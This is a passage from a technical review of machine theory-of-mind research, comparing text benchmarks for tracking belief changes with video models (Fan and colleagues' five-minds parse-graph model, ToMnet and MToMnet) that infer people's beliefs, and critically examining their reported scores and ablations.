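In text, it is easier to test whether a model can identify what someone believes before and after their belief changes. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) introduced DToM-Track, a test that uses conversations in which a language model plays both speakers. Before each remark, the model writes the speaker's thought, which the other speaker can't see. The plan for each conversation specifies when somebody's belief will change. For example, Alex thinks that a restaurant accepts same-day bookings, then learns in turn 4 that it requires 24 hours' notice.

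The test has 5,794 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing gets 25%. They cover intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge as well as beliefs. Averaged over six language models, the results were:

| What the question is about | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The belief before the change | 340 | 27.7% |
| The belief after the change | 527 | 63.9% |
| When the belief changed | 591 | 67.5% |
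| The belief at a given turn | 1,807 | 50.1% |
| What one speaker thinks the other believes | 768 | 47.2% |
| A false belief | 1,761 | 44.7% |

The models usually found the change and gave the new belief, but they did little better than chance on the old one. Two small models scored 12.1% and 15.6% on the old belief, well below chance, so they were favoring a wrong answer. That answer was probably the new belief, which is among the options in the restaurant example. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a recency bias, in which new information interferes with the retrieval of old information.

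This explanation is plausible, but speakers often introduce a change with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized", which may make changes easy to spot without any understanding of the belief. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these phrases may act as cues. The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored highest on the old belief, at 40.9%, so stronger models might well close much of the gap.

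DToM-Track also includes questions about second-order beliefs only at a particular turn, not about how they changed. TBD does label changes in what each person thinks the other believes.

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows characters over a longer period. Its test, DynToM, has 1,100 social settings, each with two characters and a sequence of five scenes. A language model first plans how the main character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions will develop, and then writes dialogue to match. Human annotators check the plans, the scenes and the questions. There are 71 questions for each setting, or 78,100 in total. About 28% concern a character's state in one scene, such as what she believes. The rest concern change: whether a state differs between two consecutive scenes, how one state influences another or why a state changed, and how a state develops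 over all five scenes.

Ten graduate students who answered a sample of the questions averaged 77.7%. Ten language models averaged 33.0%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 64.0%. GPT-4o scored 80.9% on questions about a belief in a single scene but 44.5% on questions about a change in belief. The students' scores fell less, from 83.8% to 77.6%.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o, when it answered correctly about a change, was also right about the states before and after it. Depending on the type of state, it was right about the change and both states in 13–17% of cases. In another 8–16%, it was right about the change but wrong about at least one of the states. The same problem can arise in TBD, where a program can earn full marks for the label "update" without identifying either the old belief or the new one.

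Later events also seemed to lower accuracy, much as they did in DToM-Track. When Xiao and colleagues extended the stories to seven scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy on changes between the third and fourth scenes was 26%. It rose to 47% when they removed everything after the fourth scene.

These scores are now out of date. Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*, tested newer systems on 1,420 DynToM questions, which cover 20 of the 1,100 settings. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose language model, scored 84.35%. Their own system, which generates several interpretations of each event and carries information about a character's state from one event to the next, scored 96.48%. Both scores are above the 2025 human average, although that average came from a different and much larger sample of questions. So the best systems no longer have serious trouble following changes across a short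 written story, and the 2025 results don't show that language models are unable to do it.

### What four labels leave out

The labels in TBD don't record degrees of confidence, so they can't show when a belief has only grown stronger. In the tiger game described earlier, for example, a second growl from the same side doesn't change where an agent thinks the tiger is, but it makes the agent sure enough to open a door.

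Some text benchmarks share this limitation. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can judge when evidence is strong enough to change somebody's mind. In one story, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam is a good reason for her to change her mind, but seeing a carton of almond milk nearby is not. Chan and colleagues note that "no change" is compatible with reduced confidence, so Noor may be less sure about the oat milk after seeing the carton.

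*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a finer measure based on people's ratings. In one scenario, someone offers to help, and a colleague replies that a third person was looking for somebody to do a task. The reply suggests that the listener could help by doing it. Raters judge this belief on a scale after the reply, and again after a further remark that cancels it. The update counts as successful if the first rating is above average and the second is lower. The study also includes remarks that strengthen the belief or leave it unchanged. In TBD's scheme, a remark that made somebody more certain of an object's location would get the same label as an irrelevant one.

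The four labels also don't show why a belief changed. The woman and the man both get "update" for the apple, although she moved it and he watched her do it. "Update" can describe someone who discovers the truth or someone who falls for a trick. "Disappear" seems to cover both a man who finds the backpack empty and a man who has forgotten where he put the apple. The event labels partly show why a belief changed, because they distinguish between learning something alone, by watching somebody, and together. DynToM goes further and includes questions about why a belief changed.

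These two omissions are easy to defend for silent video. A viewer can often tell that somebody has seen an apple move, but not whether they are 70% or 90% sure where it went. Annotators would probably have disagreed more over finer labels, and some of the existing labels already have very few examples.

Ignoring the content of the new belief is harder to justify, because a good score for detecting changes doesn't guarantee a good score for naming the new belief. On Chan and colleagues' 2,415 test items, one model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 82.5% on detection and 61.0% on naming, while three graduate students scored about 94% on both. Part of the model's gap reflects the format, because detection was a yes-or-no question and naming offered more options. One of the other models did better at naming.

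TBD may already contain the data needed to test both. In *tbd dataloader*, the code that prepares the dataset for Bortoletto and colleagues' network, each mind's entry for an object has a field for a location as well as a code for the change. A sixth entry, mg, seems to hold the object's actual position. The code passes only the five change labels to the network. If the location fields are complete enough, researchers could ask a model where the woman thinks her partner thinks the apple is. The answer "in the backpack" would be much better evidence of a second-order belief than "null".

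## How does the original five-minds model infer beliefs from video?

Fan and colleagues' 2021 model first locates the people and objects in each video frame. It then groups the frames into short segments, labels the segments as communication events, and uses the events to predict changes in each of the five minds. The model identifies events before beliefs because people usually change their minds for visible reasons.

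Fan and colleagues call the complete description of a video a parse graph. It has six levels:

| Level | What it contains | In the apple scene |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The whole social event | She hides the apple and he sees her do it |
| Belief changes | A label for each mind and object | "Update" for m1, m2 and m21 |
| Communication events | No communication, attention following or joint attention | Attention following |
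| Interactive segments | Short stretches of similar behaviour | She reaches into the backpack |
| Frames | Single moments | The apple is in her hand |
| People and objects | Positions, poses and gaze | The woman, the man, the apple, the laptop |

### From images to events

At the lowest level, existing programs estimate the three-dimensional positions of 26 joints on each person's body, detect objects and track them from frame to frame, and estimate the direction of each person's gaze. Depth measurements give the objects' locations. The system also matches objects across cameras, so that the apple seen through the woman's glasses is recognized as the same apple in the outside view.

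From this information the model computes measurements of each person, such as their pose and the distance from their hands to each object, and measurements of the pair, such as the angle between their lines of sight. It also builds an attention graph, which links a person to whatever they are attending to. In the apple scene, the graph should link the man to the woman but not the woman to the man, and that missing link is the closest indication in the input that she doesn't know he is there.

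A clustering algorithm then groups frames with similar measurements into segments, without human labels. One event may contain several segments. To recognise the events, the 2021 model uses a classifier trained in the same way as the one in *Understanding Human Gaze Communication by Spatio-Temporal Graph Reasoning* (2019). For that paper, Fan, Wang and colleagues labelled people's gaze in 300 clips from television shows and films. Their classifier identifies an event by how often each type of gaze occurs in it and which types follow which.

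Joint attention usually starts with eye contact. One person then looks at an object, the other follows, and they look back at each other to check that they have shared the experience. When one person only follows the other's gaze, they make no eye contact. The two events look much the same most of the time. Both people were looking at the same thing in 45% of the gaze labels for joint attention and 49% of those for gaze following. Eye contact made up 17% of the labels for joint attention and none for gaze following. A program that misses a brief glance can therefore easily mistake common ground for one-sided observation.

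The 2019 program labelled 37.1% of events correctly, compared with 22.7% for random guessing among five types. Even with the correct gaze labels, it reached only 55.9%. The 2021 model's task is easier, with three types of event and better recordings, but Fan and colleagues do not report how often it recognises events correctly.

### What an energy is

The same video can have many possible parse graphs. The model compares them by giving each one an energy, a number that is lower for more plausible descriptions. The idea comes from physics, where systems spend more of their time in low-energy states. The formula is:

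P(description) = exp(−energy) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a program that is only searching for the best description can ignore it. Adding 0.69 to the energy halves the probability.

Energies are convenient because a designer can add up quite different considerations. Suppose the classifier gives joint attention a probability of 0.5 and attention following 0.4. Suppose also that, after the kind of event that has just ended, joint attention comes next 10% of the time and attention following 50%. If these two considerations have equal weight and nothing else matters, the energies are:

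joint attention: −log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 3.00

attention following: −log 0.4 − log 0.5 = 1.61

Attention following wins, and is four times as probable, although the classifier alone preferred joint attention.

The full energy has six main terms. Three belong to the prior, which measures how plausible a description is before the program compares it with the video. The other three belong to the likelihood, which measures how well the description fits the video.

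| Term | Part | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | Prior | Chopping the video into many short events |
| Event patterns | Prior | Events that rarely follow each other or occur together |
| Belief sequences | Prior | Unlikely successions of belief changes |
| Grouping | Likelihood | Behaviour that varies a lot within an event, or too little between events |
| Event labels | Likelihood | Labels that the event classifier considers improbable |
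| Belief changes | Likelihood | Changes that the belief classifier considers improbable |

Nine adjustable weights determine how much the terms and their parts count.

The prior on belief sequences is meant to rule out impossible histories, such as two "occur" labels in a row, or an "occur" straight after an "update". Within an event of type *e*, it multiplies together, for each frame *t*:

p(Δ*ₜ*₊₁ | Δ*ₜ*, *e*) × p(Δ*ₜ* | *e*)

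Here Δ*ₜ* is the set of changes in the five minds at frame *t*. The energy is the negative logarithm of the product, multiplied by a weight. Before weighting, a step with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a step with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so one nearly impossible step can cause an otherwise good description to be rejected.

This prior is weaker than it sounds because it compares only neighbouring frames. About 99% of the labels are "null", so two real changes rarely fall in neighbouring frames. If a man becomes aware of an apple, nothing happens for a second, and the model then labels him as becoming aware of it again, the formula does not directly penalize the repetition.

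The likelihood term for beliefs looks further back. As Fan and colleagues write it, the classifier estimates:

p(Δ*ₜ*₊₁ | *g*ₜ₊₁, *e*, all changes since the event began)

where *g*ₜ₊₁ is the attention graph for the new frame. This could catch the repeated "occur", but only within one event. Suppose the man leaves the room while the apple is in the backpack, and comes back later to find the backpack empty. The right label is "disappear", because he used to think the apple was there. If he formed that belief during an earlier event, the formula does not include it. The five minds were designed to store exactly this kind of information, so it is odd that the classifier's inputs contain recent changes in the minds but not their current contents.

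### Finding the best description

Trying every description would take far too long. If a video has 20 segments, and each segment after the first either continues the current event or starts a new one of three types, there are 3 × 4¹⁹ ways to divide and label it, or about 825 billion. Fan and colleagues use beam search, which builds descriptions from left to right and keeps only a few promising ones at each step:

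1. Start with an empty description.
2. For each description kept so far, propose *m* possible next events. Each proposal specifies which segments the event covers and what type of event it is.
3. Score every extended description, reusing the score of the part already built.
4. Keep the *n* best and discard the rest.
5. Repeat until there is nothing left to add, then return the best description.

If *n* is 2 and the apple video has four segments, the two descriptions kept after the first step might both begin with "no communication", one covering the first segment and the other covering the first two. The program extends both and again keeps only the best two results. One extension may label the hiding of the apple as attention following and another as joint attention. With 20 segments and *m* and *n* both set to 10, the program would score at most 2,000 extensions. However, it can discard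 a description that looks poor early on but would have turned out best.

The program settles the events through its search, then predicts the most probable belief changes given each event. Evidence about beliefs therefore cannot correct a mistaken event in the published algorithm, although Fan and colleagues describe the inference as joint and the energy formula covers both events and beliefs. For example, if the program mistakenly labels the apple scene as joint attention, it then predicts beliefs as if the two people were looking at the apple together.

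Training follows the same order. The event classifier learns from human event labels, and the program tries different weights for the event terms, keeping those that give the fewest errors. It then does the same for beliefs.

The model outputs change labels, which must then be used to fill the slots. In principle this is simple. An "update" in m2 would write the apple's detected location into the man's slot, and a "null" would leave the old location there. A single missed update would then leave the slot wrong until the next change. Fan and colleagues score only the labels, so their results do not show how accurate the stored beliefs would be after a minute of video.

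### How well it works

Fan and colleagues compared the model with random guessing and four neural networks. The plain CNN (convolutional neural network) classifies belief changes from image features alone. The next network adds an LSTM and HOG features, which summarise the directions of edges, from the part of the image the person is looking at. The last two networks have a memory of their earlier predictions, and one of them uses the same pose, gaze and hand measurements as the full model. The scores are macro F1, and the "null" row is calculated from the label counts for the whole dataset.

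| Method | m1 | m2 | m12 | m21 | m^c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Always "null" | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| CNN | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| CNN with HOG and LSTM | 0.167 | 0.132 | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.187 |
| CNN with HOG and memory | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.155 | 0.244 |
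| Same measurements, with memory | 0.274 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.242 |
| Full model | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.351 | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.375 |

The full model averages 0.375, against 0.244 for the best network. However, none of the networks does better on average than a program that ignores the video and always outputs "null". On the common mind (m^c), the plain CNN, which may only be outputting "null", scores higher than both networks with a memory. The full model's lead over the "null" program is about 0.13 on average and only 0.05 for the common mind. Bortoletto and colleagues later reported beating existing methods by a large margin with a much smaller network.

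Fan and colleagues' precision scores give a better idea of what 0.299 means. The full model's macro precision on m^c is 0.278. This is the average of the precisions for four labels, which therefore add up to 1.11. The precision for "null" must be almost exactly 1, since nearly all the true labels are "null". That leaves about 0.11 for "occur", "disappear" and "update" combined. Even if all of it came from "update", only about one in nine of the predicted updates to the common mind would be right.

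The model is better at ranking moments than at labelling them. Fan, Qiu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve for each label in *Supplementary Material for Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*. This is the probability that the model scores a random true case of the label higher than a random case of something else, so guessing gets 0.5. For "update", the areas run from 0.82 to 0.99, so the model ranks these cases well. But only about one label in 860 is an update to the common mind, so the model will still raise many false alarms when it looks for them. The label "occur" marks when somebody first becomes aware of an object. Its areas run from 0.42 to 0.67, so the model is often little better than guessing.

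In the main results, the scores fall in the same order as the number of examples, and the common mind has the fewest, with 204 changes. A model would probably do worst on the common mind even if all five minds were equally easy to understand. The results therefore don't establish that second-order beliefs are harder to infer than first-order ones, or that common ground is harder still, though both may be true.

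### How much the events contribute

Fan and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in understanding the situation at a high level, not in the low-level measurements. The network with the same measurements as the full model scores only 0.242, which supports the claim that the difficulty isn't in the measurements. The best evidence that it lies in high-level understanding comes from ablations, in which researchers remove or replace part of a model to see how much it matters.

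Using the original segments without merging them into longer events lowers the average from 0.375 to 0.320. Choosing event labels only by how often events follow or accompany each other gives 0.326, and assigning the labels at random gives 0.328.

Random labels contain no information about what is happening between the two people, yet the model still scores well above every baseline with them. It keeps about two-thirds of its 0.133 lead over the network with the same measurements, so recognising events correctly can account for at most about a third of that lead. Fan and colleagues do not test the model without the attention graph or without the prior on belief sequences, so it is unclear where the other two-thirds comes from.

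The gains from proper event labels are also in a surprising place:

| Mind | Random event labels | Full model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.068 |
| m2 | 0.366 | 0.443 | 0.077 |
| m12 | 0.304 | 0.351 | 0.047 |
| m21 | 0.328 | 0.349 | 0.021 |
| m^c | 0.278 | 0.299 | 0.021 |

Events help most with first-order beliefs and least with the common mind, m^c. The order ought to be reversed, because the common mind changes only during joint attention, while first-order beliefs change during all three types of event. One possible explanation is that the classifier often confuses joint attention with attention following, which would hurt m^c most. Another is that 204 examples are too few to learn from, whatever the events are.

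The improvement across all five minds is some evidence that the gain is real. But the test set has only 26 videos, results on rare labels can change macro F1 substantially, and Fan and colleagues report no margins of error. The differences between the three ablations are too small to interpret. The full model also had a training advantage over the neural networks, because it learned from human labels for both events and beliefs, while they learned only from the belief labels.

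### Summarising videos

Fan and colleagues also used the model to pick out the most important frames of a video. They scored each frame by adding the predicted probabilities of "occur" and "disappear", because these mark significant changes in belief. They then showed 33 non-experts some videos, followed by the frames chosen by the five-minds model and by three existing summary programs, in a varied order. The participants picked the set of frames that best described each video, and they preferred the five-minds model's choices by a significant margin.

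In the video of the hidden teddy bear, the frames the model chose cover nearly all the crucial moments and resemble the ones people chose. The other programs rely mostly on what the images look like, and their frames tend to bunch together in a few parts of the story.

This is good evidence that the model makes useful summaries of social videos, but much weaker evidence that it infers beliefs correctly, because nobody asked the participants what the people in the videos believed. The scoring rule leaves out "update", which makes up about 91% of the belief changes in the dataset, and depends heavily on "occur", which the model ranks poorly. The rule also doesn't separate the five minds, so the second-order beliefs and the common mind may have contributed nothing.

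The participants' preference could have simpler explanations. Objects tend to appear and vanish at important points in a story, so a program that tracked only the teddy bear might choose similar frames. Fan and colleagues also note that their model spreads its frames more evenly over the video. Frames taken at regular intervals would be evenly spread without any model, but the study did not include them.

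## How does a neural network with one module per person represent beliefs?

Fan and colleagues' 2021 model depends on a hand-designed hierarchy of events. A neural network can instead learn its own summary of each person from examples. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried this with software agents that move around small grids. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts. A character net summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, a mental-state net summarises the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode, and a prediction net uses both summaries to predict the agent's next moves.

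"Machine Theory of Mind" tests whether ToMnet allows for false beliefs, using a grid version of the chocolate story. Each agent prefers one of four coloured objects but must first step on a star, and it can see only the five-by-five block of squares around it. When it reaches the star, there is a 10% chance that the objects swap places. If this happens out of sight, the agent heads back to where its favourite object used to be. ToMnet predicted that nearby swaps would change an agent's next move and that distant ones mostly would not. It did so even though it receives the whole grid, swaps included, and could easily have made the three-year-old's mistake of predicting from where the object really is. The results were much the same when its training had included no swaps.

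This doesn't require much of a theory of mind, because an observer that had learned only that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move would make similar predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues warn against crediting the ability to any special feature of ToMnet's architecture, which they call very straightforward. They also trained ToMnet to output beliefs directly, using the agents' reports of where they believed each object was. People rarely report their beliefs so completely. Each agent was alone on its grid, so there were no second-order beliefs to learn.

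Bortoletto and colleagues' MToMnet (multimodal theory-of-mind network) processes videos of two people, using a separate learned module, called a MindNet, for each person. It uses annotators' labels instead of the agents' reports.

### Two modules and a shared scene

For the TBD dataset, MToMnet takes in clips of five frames. The scene input consists of the video from the outside camera and the boxes that mark where the objects are. The input for each person consists of the video from their glasses, their pose and their gaze. Shared encoders turn the scene input into a list of numbers, and each MindNet does the same for its own person's input. A small convolutional network processes the video frames, and a graph network processes the poses by combining the numbers for each joint with those for the joints attached to it.

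For person 1, the steps are:

x1 = scene features ‖ person 1's features

h1, c1 = LSTM1(LN(x1))

P(label *i* | x1) ∝ exp(FC(h1)ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ joins two lists end to end. LN rescales the numbers to a standard range, and FC is a fully connected layer, which computes weighted sums. The LSTM reads the five frames forwards and backwards and produces an output, h1, and a cell state, c1, which is its memory of the clip. Person 2's module works the same way but has its own weights.

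In the basic version, the two modules don't exchange information. Both receive the outside view, though, so module 1's input can include things that person 1 cannot see. In the apple scene, that view shows the man by the door, so module 1 has to learn from the labels when to ignore part of its input.

Each clip is a separate example, so the memory starts empty every time. The woman decided that her partner had left and then hid the apple, and a five-frame clip may not include the moment she decided. The network would have to infer her belief from what is visible in the clip, such as her not looking towards the door. Unlike the five minds, MToMnet has no slot that keeps an old belief until something changes it.

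The network may not receive information about which object a label concerns. The published code in *tbd dataloader* passes on the boxes for all the objects in a scene, but the lines that would pass on the identity of that object are disabled. Unless the network gets this information in some other way, "update" means only that somebody's belief about something has changed.

### Three ways to link the modules

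Bortoletto and colleagues say there is no clear theoretical framework for building theory of mind into neural networks, so they tried three kinds of link, each inspired by earlier research.

The simplest is re-ranking, which leaves the modules as they are and combines their predictions. The idea comes from referential games, in which a speaker describes an object so that a listener can pick it out. In one system for playing them, the speaker uses an internal model of the listener to re-rank the things it might say. MToMnet uses the predictions for one person to re-rank those for the other:

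b1 = the label *i* with the highest P(*i* | x1)^τ × P(*i* | x2)

b2 = the label *i* with the highest P(*i* | x2)^τ × P(*i* | x1)

The larger the weight τ, the less one person's predictions affect the other's. Bortoletto and colleagues set it to 2. Suppose there are only two possible labels, "null" and "update". Module 1 gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and module 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The scores for person 1 are:

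null: 0.6² × 0.2 = 0.072

update: 0.4² × 0.8 = 0.128

Person 1's prediction therefore changes from "null" to "update". Person 2's stays at "update", by 0.256 to 0.024. With these probabilities, τ would have to be above about 3.4 for person 1's prediction to stay at "null".

Re-ranking pushes the two predictions towards agreement, which is sensible when both people watch the apple move but strange when they know different things. In the apple scene, the woman's belief about the man's mind (m12) should get "null" and his belief about hers (m21) should get "update". If the rule pairs these two outputs, which is the natural pairing, then with the numbers above it replaces a correct m12 with a wrong one.

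A link called implicit communication works earlier, before the modules make any predictions. It combines each module's output with the other module's memory:

z1 = FC(h1) ⋆ c2

z2 = FC(h2) ⋆ c1

The star stands for one of four operations. For the lists (1, 2) and (3, 0.5), addition gives (4, 2.5), multiplication gives (3, 1) and concatenation gives (1, 2, 3, 0.5). The fourth, cross-attention, uses the two lists to compute how much of one to mix into the other.

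The last link, common ground, first merges the two memories into a single vector and then combines this with each module's output:

cg = FC(c1 ‖ c2)

z1 = FC(h1) ⋆ cg

z2 = FC(h2) ⋆ cg

Bortoletto and colleagues take the name "common ground" from Tomasello, who uses it broadly to mean shared experience. They build the vector from the cell states because these store information over time.

The name "common ground" overstates what cg represents, because the formula merges the two memories whether or not the people have shared anything. When the man secretly watches the woman hide the apple, whatever his module has retained about it goes into cg, and from there into z1. The same would happen with the two people on either side of the glass. Nothing in the formula separates what the two people share from what only one of them knows.

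### What each output reads

TBD requires labels for five minds, but MToMnet has only two modules, so MToMnet uses five classification layers, or heads. Each head turns a vector into probabilities for the four labels. The last column shows the right answers for the apple scene.

| Head | Vector it reads | Right label as she hides the apple |
|---|---|---|
| m1: her belief | z1 | Update |
| m12: her belief about his mind | z1 | Null |
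| m2: his belief | z2 | Update |
| m21: his belief about her mind | z2 | Update |
| m^c: the common mind | z1 × z2, number by number | Null |

In the unlinked version, h1 and h2 take the place of z1 and z2.

Multiplication is a reasonable choice for the common mind because it removes any feature that is absent for either person. For example, if z1 is (2, 0) and z2 is (3, 5), the product is (6, 0). But the network isn't constrained to use the product this way, and two negative numbers also multiply to a positive one.

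Computing m12 from the woman's vector also makes sense, because what she thinks he believes depends on what she can see of him, and her module receives the view from her glasses. But the m1 and m12 heads take the same vector as input and often have to produce different outputs, as in this case. The vector has to contain enough information for both, and each head has to learn which parts to use.

### Where the improvement comes from

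The macro F1 scores on TBD below are averages over three training runs. The 2021 model's score is included but is only loosely comparable, because Fan and colleagues used a different split of the data and their test set had a much larger share of "null" labels.

| Method | m1 | m2 | m12 | m21 | m^c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 model | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.351 | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.375 |
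| MToMnet, unlinked | 0.276 | 0.473 | 0.313 | 0.473 | 0.566 | 0.420 |
| Re-ranking | 0.442 | 0.313 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.459 | 0.405 |
| Implicit communication, addition | 0.465 | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.561 | 0.488 |
| Implicit communication, cross-attention | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.462 | 0.274 | 0.554 | 0.401 |
| Common ground, concatenation | 0.477 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.488 |

Linking the modules through the common-ground vector raises the average from 0.420 to 0.488. All four versions of this link score between 0.481 and 0.488, while the versions of implicit communication range from 0.401 to 0.488. The size of the network doesn't explain the gain, since the link adds only 8,512 adjustable numbers to the original 465,716, less than 2%.

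The whole improvement in the average score comes from m1 and m12, whose heads both read person 1's vector. With the common-ground link, m1 rises by 0.201 and m12 by 0.139. Among the other three scores, m2 falls by 0.013, m21 falls by 0.006 and m^c rises by 0.017, a combined loss of 0.002.

The link may help because it lets the network reason about each person in light of the other, as Bortoletto and colleagues intended. Alternatively, module 1 may work badly on its own, and the link may help by giving that module's heads better input.

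The evidence suggests that linking the modules repairs a weakness in module 1. Nothing about the task makes person 1 harder to understand than person 2. The 2021 model scores about the same for both, and the two people's labels have similar frequencies in MToMnet's test set. Yet the unlinked network scores 0.276 for m1 and 0.473 for m2. If module 1 had matched module 2, scoring 0.473 for both m1 and m12, the unlinked network's average would have been 0.492, slightly higher than that of any linked network.

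The largest gain, on the woman's first-order belief (m1), also fits poorly with a theory-of-mind explanation. That belief depends mainly on what she has seen and done, and the network already receives her view, her pose and the outside video. Reasoning about her partner's mind should matter more for m12 and m21, but m21 did not improve.

Re-ranking shows the same thing more crudely. Mostly, it improves the weaker module at the expense of the stronger one. It raises m1 by 0.166 and lowers m2 by 0.160, so their average goes from 0.375 to 0.378. The average of m12 and m21 goes from 0.393 to 0.405.

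It is unclear why module 1 is weak. Missing gaze data may contribute, but gaze seems to matter too little to explain such a large gap. *tbd dataloader* loads gaze for only one of the two people, because only one pair of glasses tracked the wearer's eyes. If module 2 usually received this data, module 1 would start at a disadvantage, and a link would help make up for it. However, when Bortoletto and colleagues removed gaze, pose and object boxes from the common-ground network, leaving only the video, its average fell by just 0.039.

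In the cross-attention version of implicit communication, however, module 1 does well and module 2 fails, scoring 0.257 for m2 and 0.274 for m21. So either module can end up weak, which looks more like a problem with training than a lack of information about one person. The two modules have separate weights, so module 2 can't use what module 1 learns about reading a glance. A network with the same weights for both people would be a useful comparison, because it couldn't have one good module and one bad one.

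A still better comparison would keep the link but feed it the other person's memory from an unrelated clip. If m1 and m12 improved just as much, the improvement could not be due to information about the other person. Bortoletto and colleagues report neither experiment.

The common mind was the 2021 model's worst category and is MToMnet's best. The unlinked network already scores 0.566 on it, so the common-ground vector contributes little to the final 0.583. The increase of 0.017 is statistically significant by Bortoletto and colleagues' test, but so is the small fall in m2.

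The second-order belief scores of about 0.47 may also reflect a limit that no link has removed. A network that labelled every "null" and "update" correctly but never recognised "occur" or "disappear" would get a macro F1 of just under 0.5 for m12 and m21. MToMnet may be close to this pattern, or it may make more mistakes on the common labels and get some of the rare ones right. Scores for each label would show which, but the paper reports only the averages.

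In their discussion, Bortoletto and colleagues describe much larger gains than these. Citing the average score, they write that explicit modelling improved on the unlinked network by up to 60% on TBD, but the average rose from 0.420 to 0.488, a relative gain of 16%. The 60% figure fits a separate analysis of first-order false beliefs, in which accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.78. For BOSS, they give a gain of 19%, but the scores give about 12%, and 19% fits a comparison with a network that has only one module. These look like mistakes in matching numbers to tables, but the larger figures make the case for explicit modelling seem much stronger than it is.

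### What makes the modelling explicit?

Bortoletto and colleagues call a network "explicit" if it has a built-in mechanism that lets information about one person affect predictions about the other. They support this approach partly with the network's scores, and they also argue that ideas from cognitive science can achieve some of what researchers usually use larger models for. On BOSS, MToMnet has about 460,000 adjustable numbers, compared with at least 21 million in the earlier networks, and trains in under 3 hours, compared with 17 to 20. They also say that the two modules' activations are clearly distinct and that the common-ground vector would extend easily to more than two people.

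MToMnet is efficient, but the links don't make it so, since the unlinked network is slightly smaller. The savings are less consistent on TBD, where MToMnet has about half as many trainable parameters as one earlier network and about a third as many as another, but nearly three times as many as the remaining two, which score much lower.

The argument about larger groups is better. As a group grows, re-ranking would multiply more probabilities, so their product could shrink towards zero, and joining every pair of memories would produce very long vectors. A single common-ground vector avoids both problems, but in the *Hamlet* scene it would merge what Polonius shares with Gertrude and what Gertrude shares with Hamlet.

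An older argument for this kind of design is that people can inspect it. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) argues that most deep networks for modelling agents predict only behaviour and ignore mental states, which makes false beliefs harder to discover. It proposes a modular network for inferring intentions instead. MToMnet is partly open to inspection. Its five outputs have clear meanings, so a user can compare the label for m12 with the label for m2, but the vectors that produce them are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning.

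The main objection is that only the training labels, and nothing in the architecture, make m12 a belief about a belief. The m1 and m12 heads have the same form and read the same vector. If someone swapped the m1 and m12 labels throughout the training data, and did the same for m2 and m21, the network could learn the new arrangement just as well, and each head would predict what its counterpart had predicted before.

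In the interactive POMDP described earlier, by contrast, the model of the other agent has its own beliefs, which the program infers from what that agent has probably observed. Exchanging the levels would break the program. MToMnet's links pass information from the man's module to the woman's, but it has no component that estimates, from the woman's point of view, what the man has seen and then derives a belief from that estimate. The information passed is sometimes the wrong information to use, because her belief about him should not depend on facts about him that she has no way of knowing.

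One could reply that the labels may be enough. ToMnet's designers gave it no special mechanism for false beliefs, yet its predictions reflected the limits of what agents could see. If the m12 head always responded to what the woman could observe of the man, and never to what he was secretly doing, it would be natural to say that it represented her belief about his mind, however it had learned to. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from the network's behaviour. MToMnet's TBD scores are weak evidence. The m12 head often agrees with the annotators, but the right answer for 1,033 of the 1,361 test clips is "null", meaning that the belief about the other person hasn't changed. Those clips give the network little to work out.

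The same group's work on a different task gives another reason for caution. In *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) studied partners with different skills and knowledge who talk to work out the missing parts of a plan. Earlier work had suggested that modelling the partner's mind helped to predict this missing knowledge. The researchers improved the underlying model by representing plans as graphs and using the constraints of the task, which nearly doubled performance at predicting one's own missing knowledge. As the model improved, the benefit of theory-of-mind modelling shrank.

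The TBD results fit this pattern closely, since the link helps a module that performs badly and does nothing for one that performs well. The planning study shows why a gain over a weak starting point is poor evidence for theory of mind, and why the unlinked network needs to be as good as possible before anyone adds a link. It can't show that links are useless for MToMnet, because conversation about a plan is very different from silent video.

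### Later designs

MToMnet's arrangement of one recurrent module per person has had few direct successors, and explicit theory-of-mind stages now more often consist of language models. *MetaMind* (2025) divides social reasoning in conversation among several language-model agents. The first, called the Theory-of-Mind Agent, generates hypotheses about a user's mental state, such as what the user intends or feels, and the later stages build on them. These hypotheses are more explicit than MToMnet's representations because they are in words a person can read. A form of the objection about labels still applies, because the designers assigned the agent the job of modelling minds, and its hypotheses can be bad even though they are readable.

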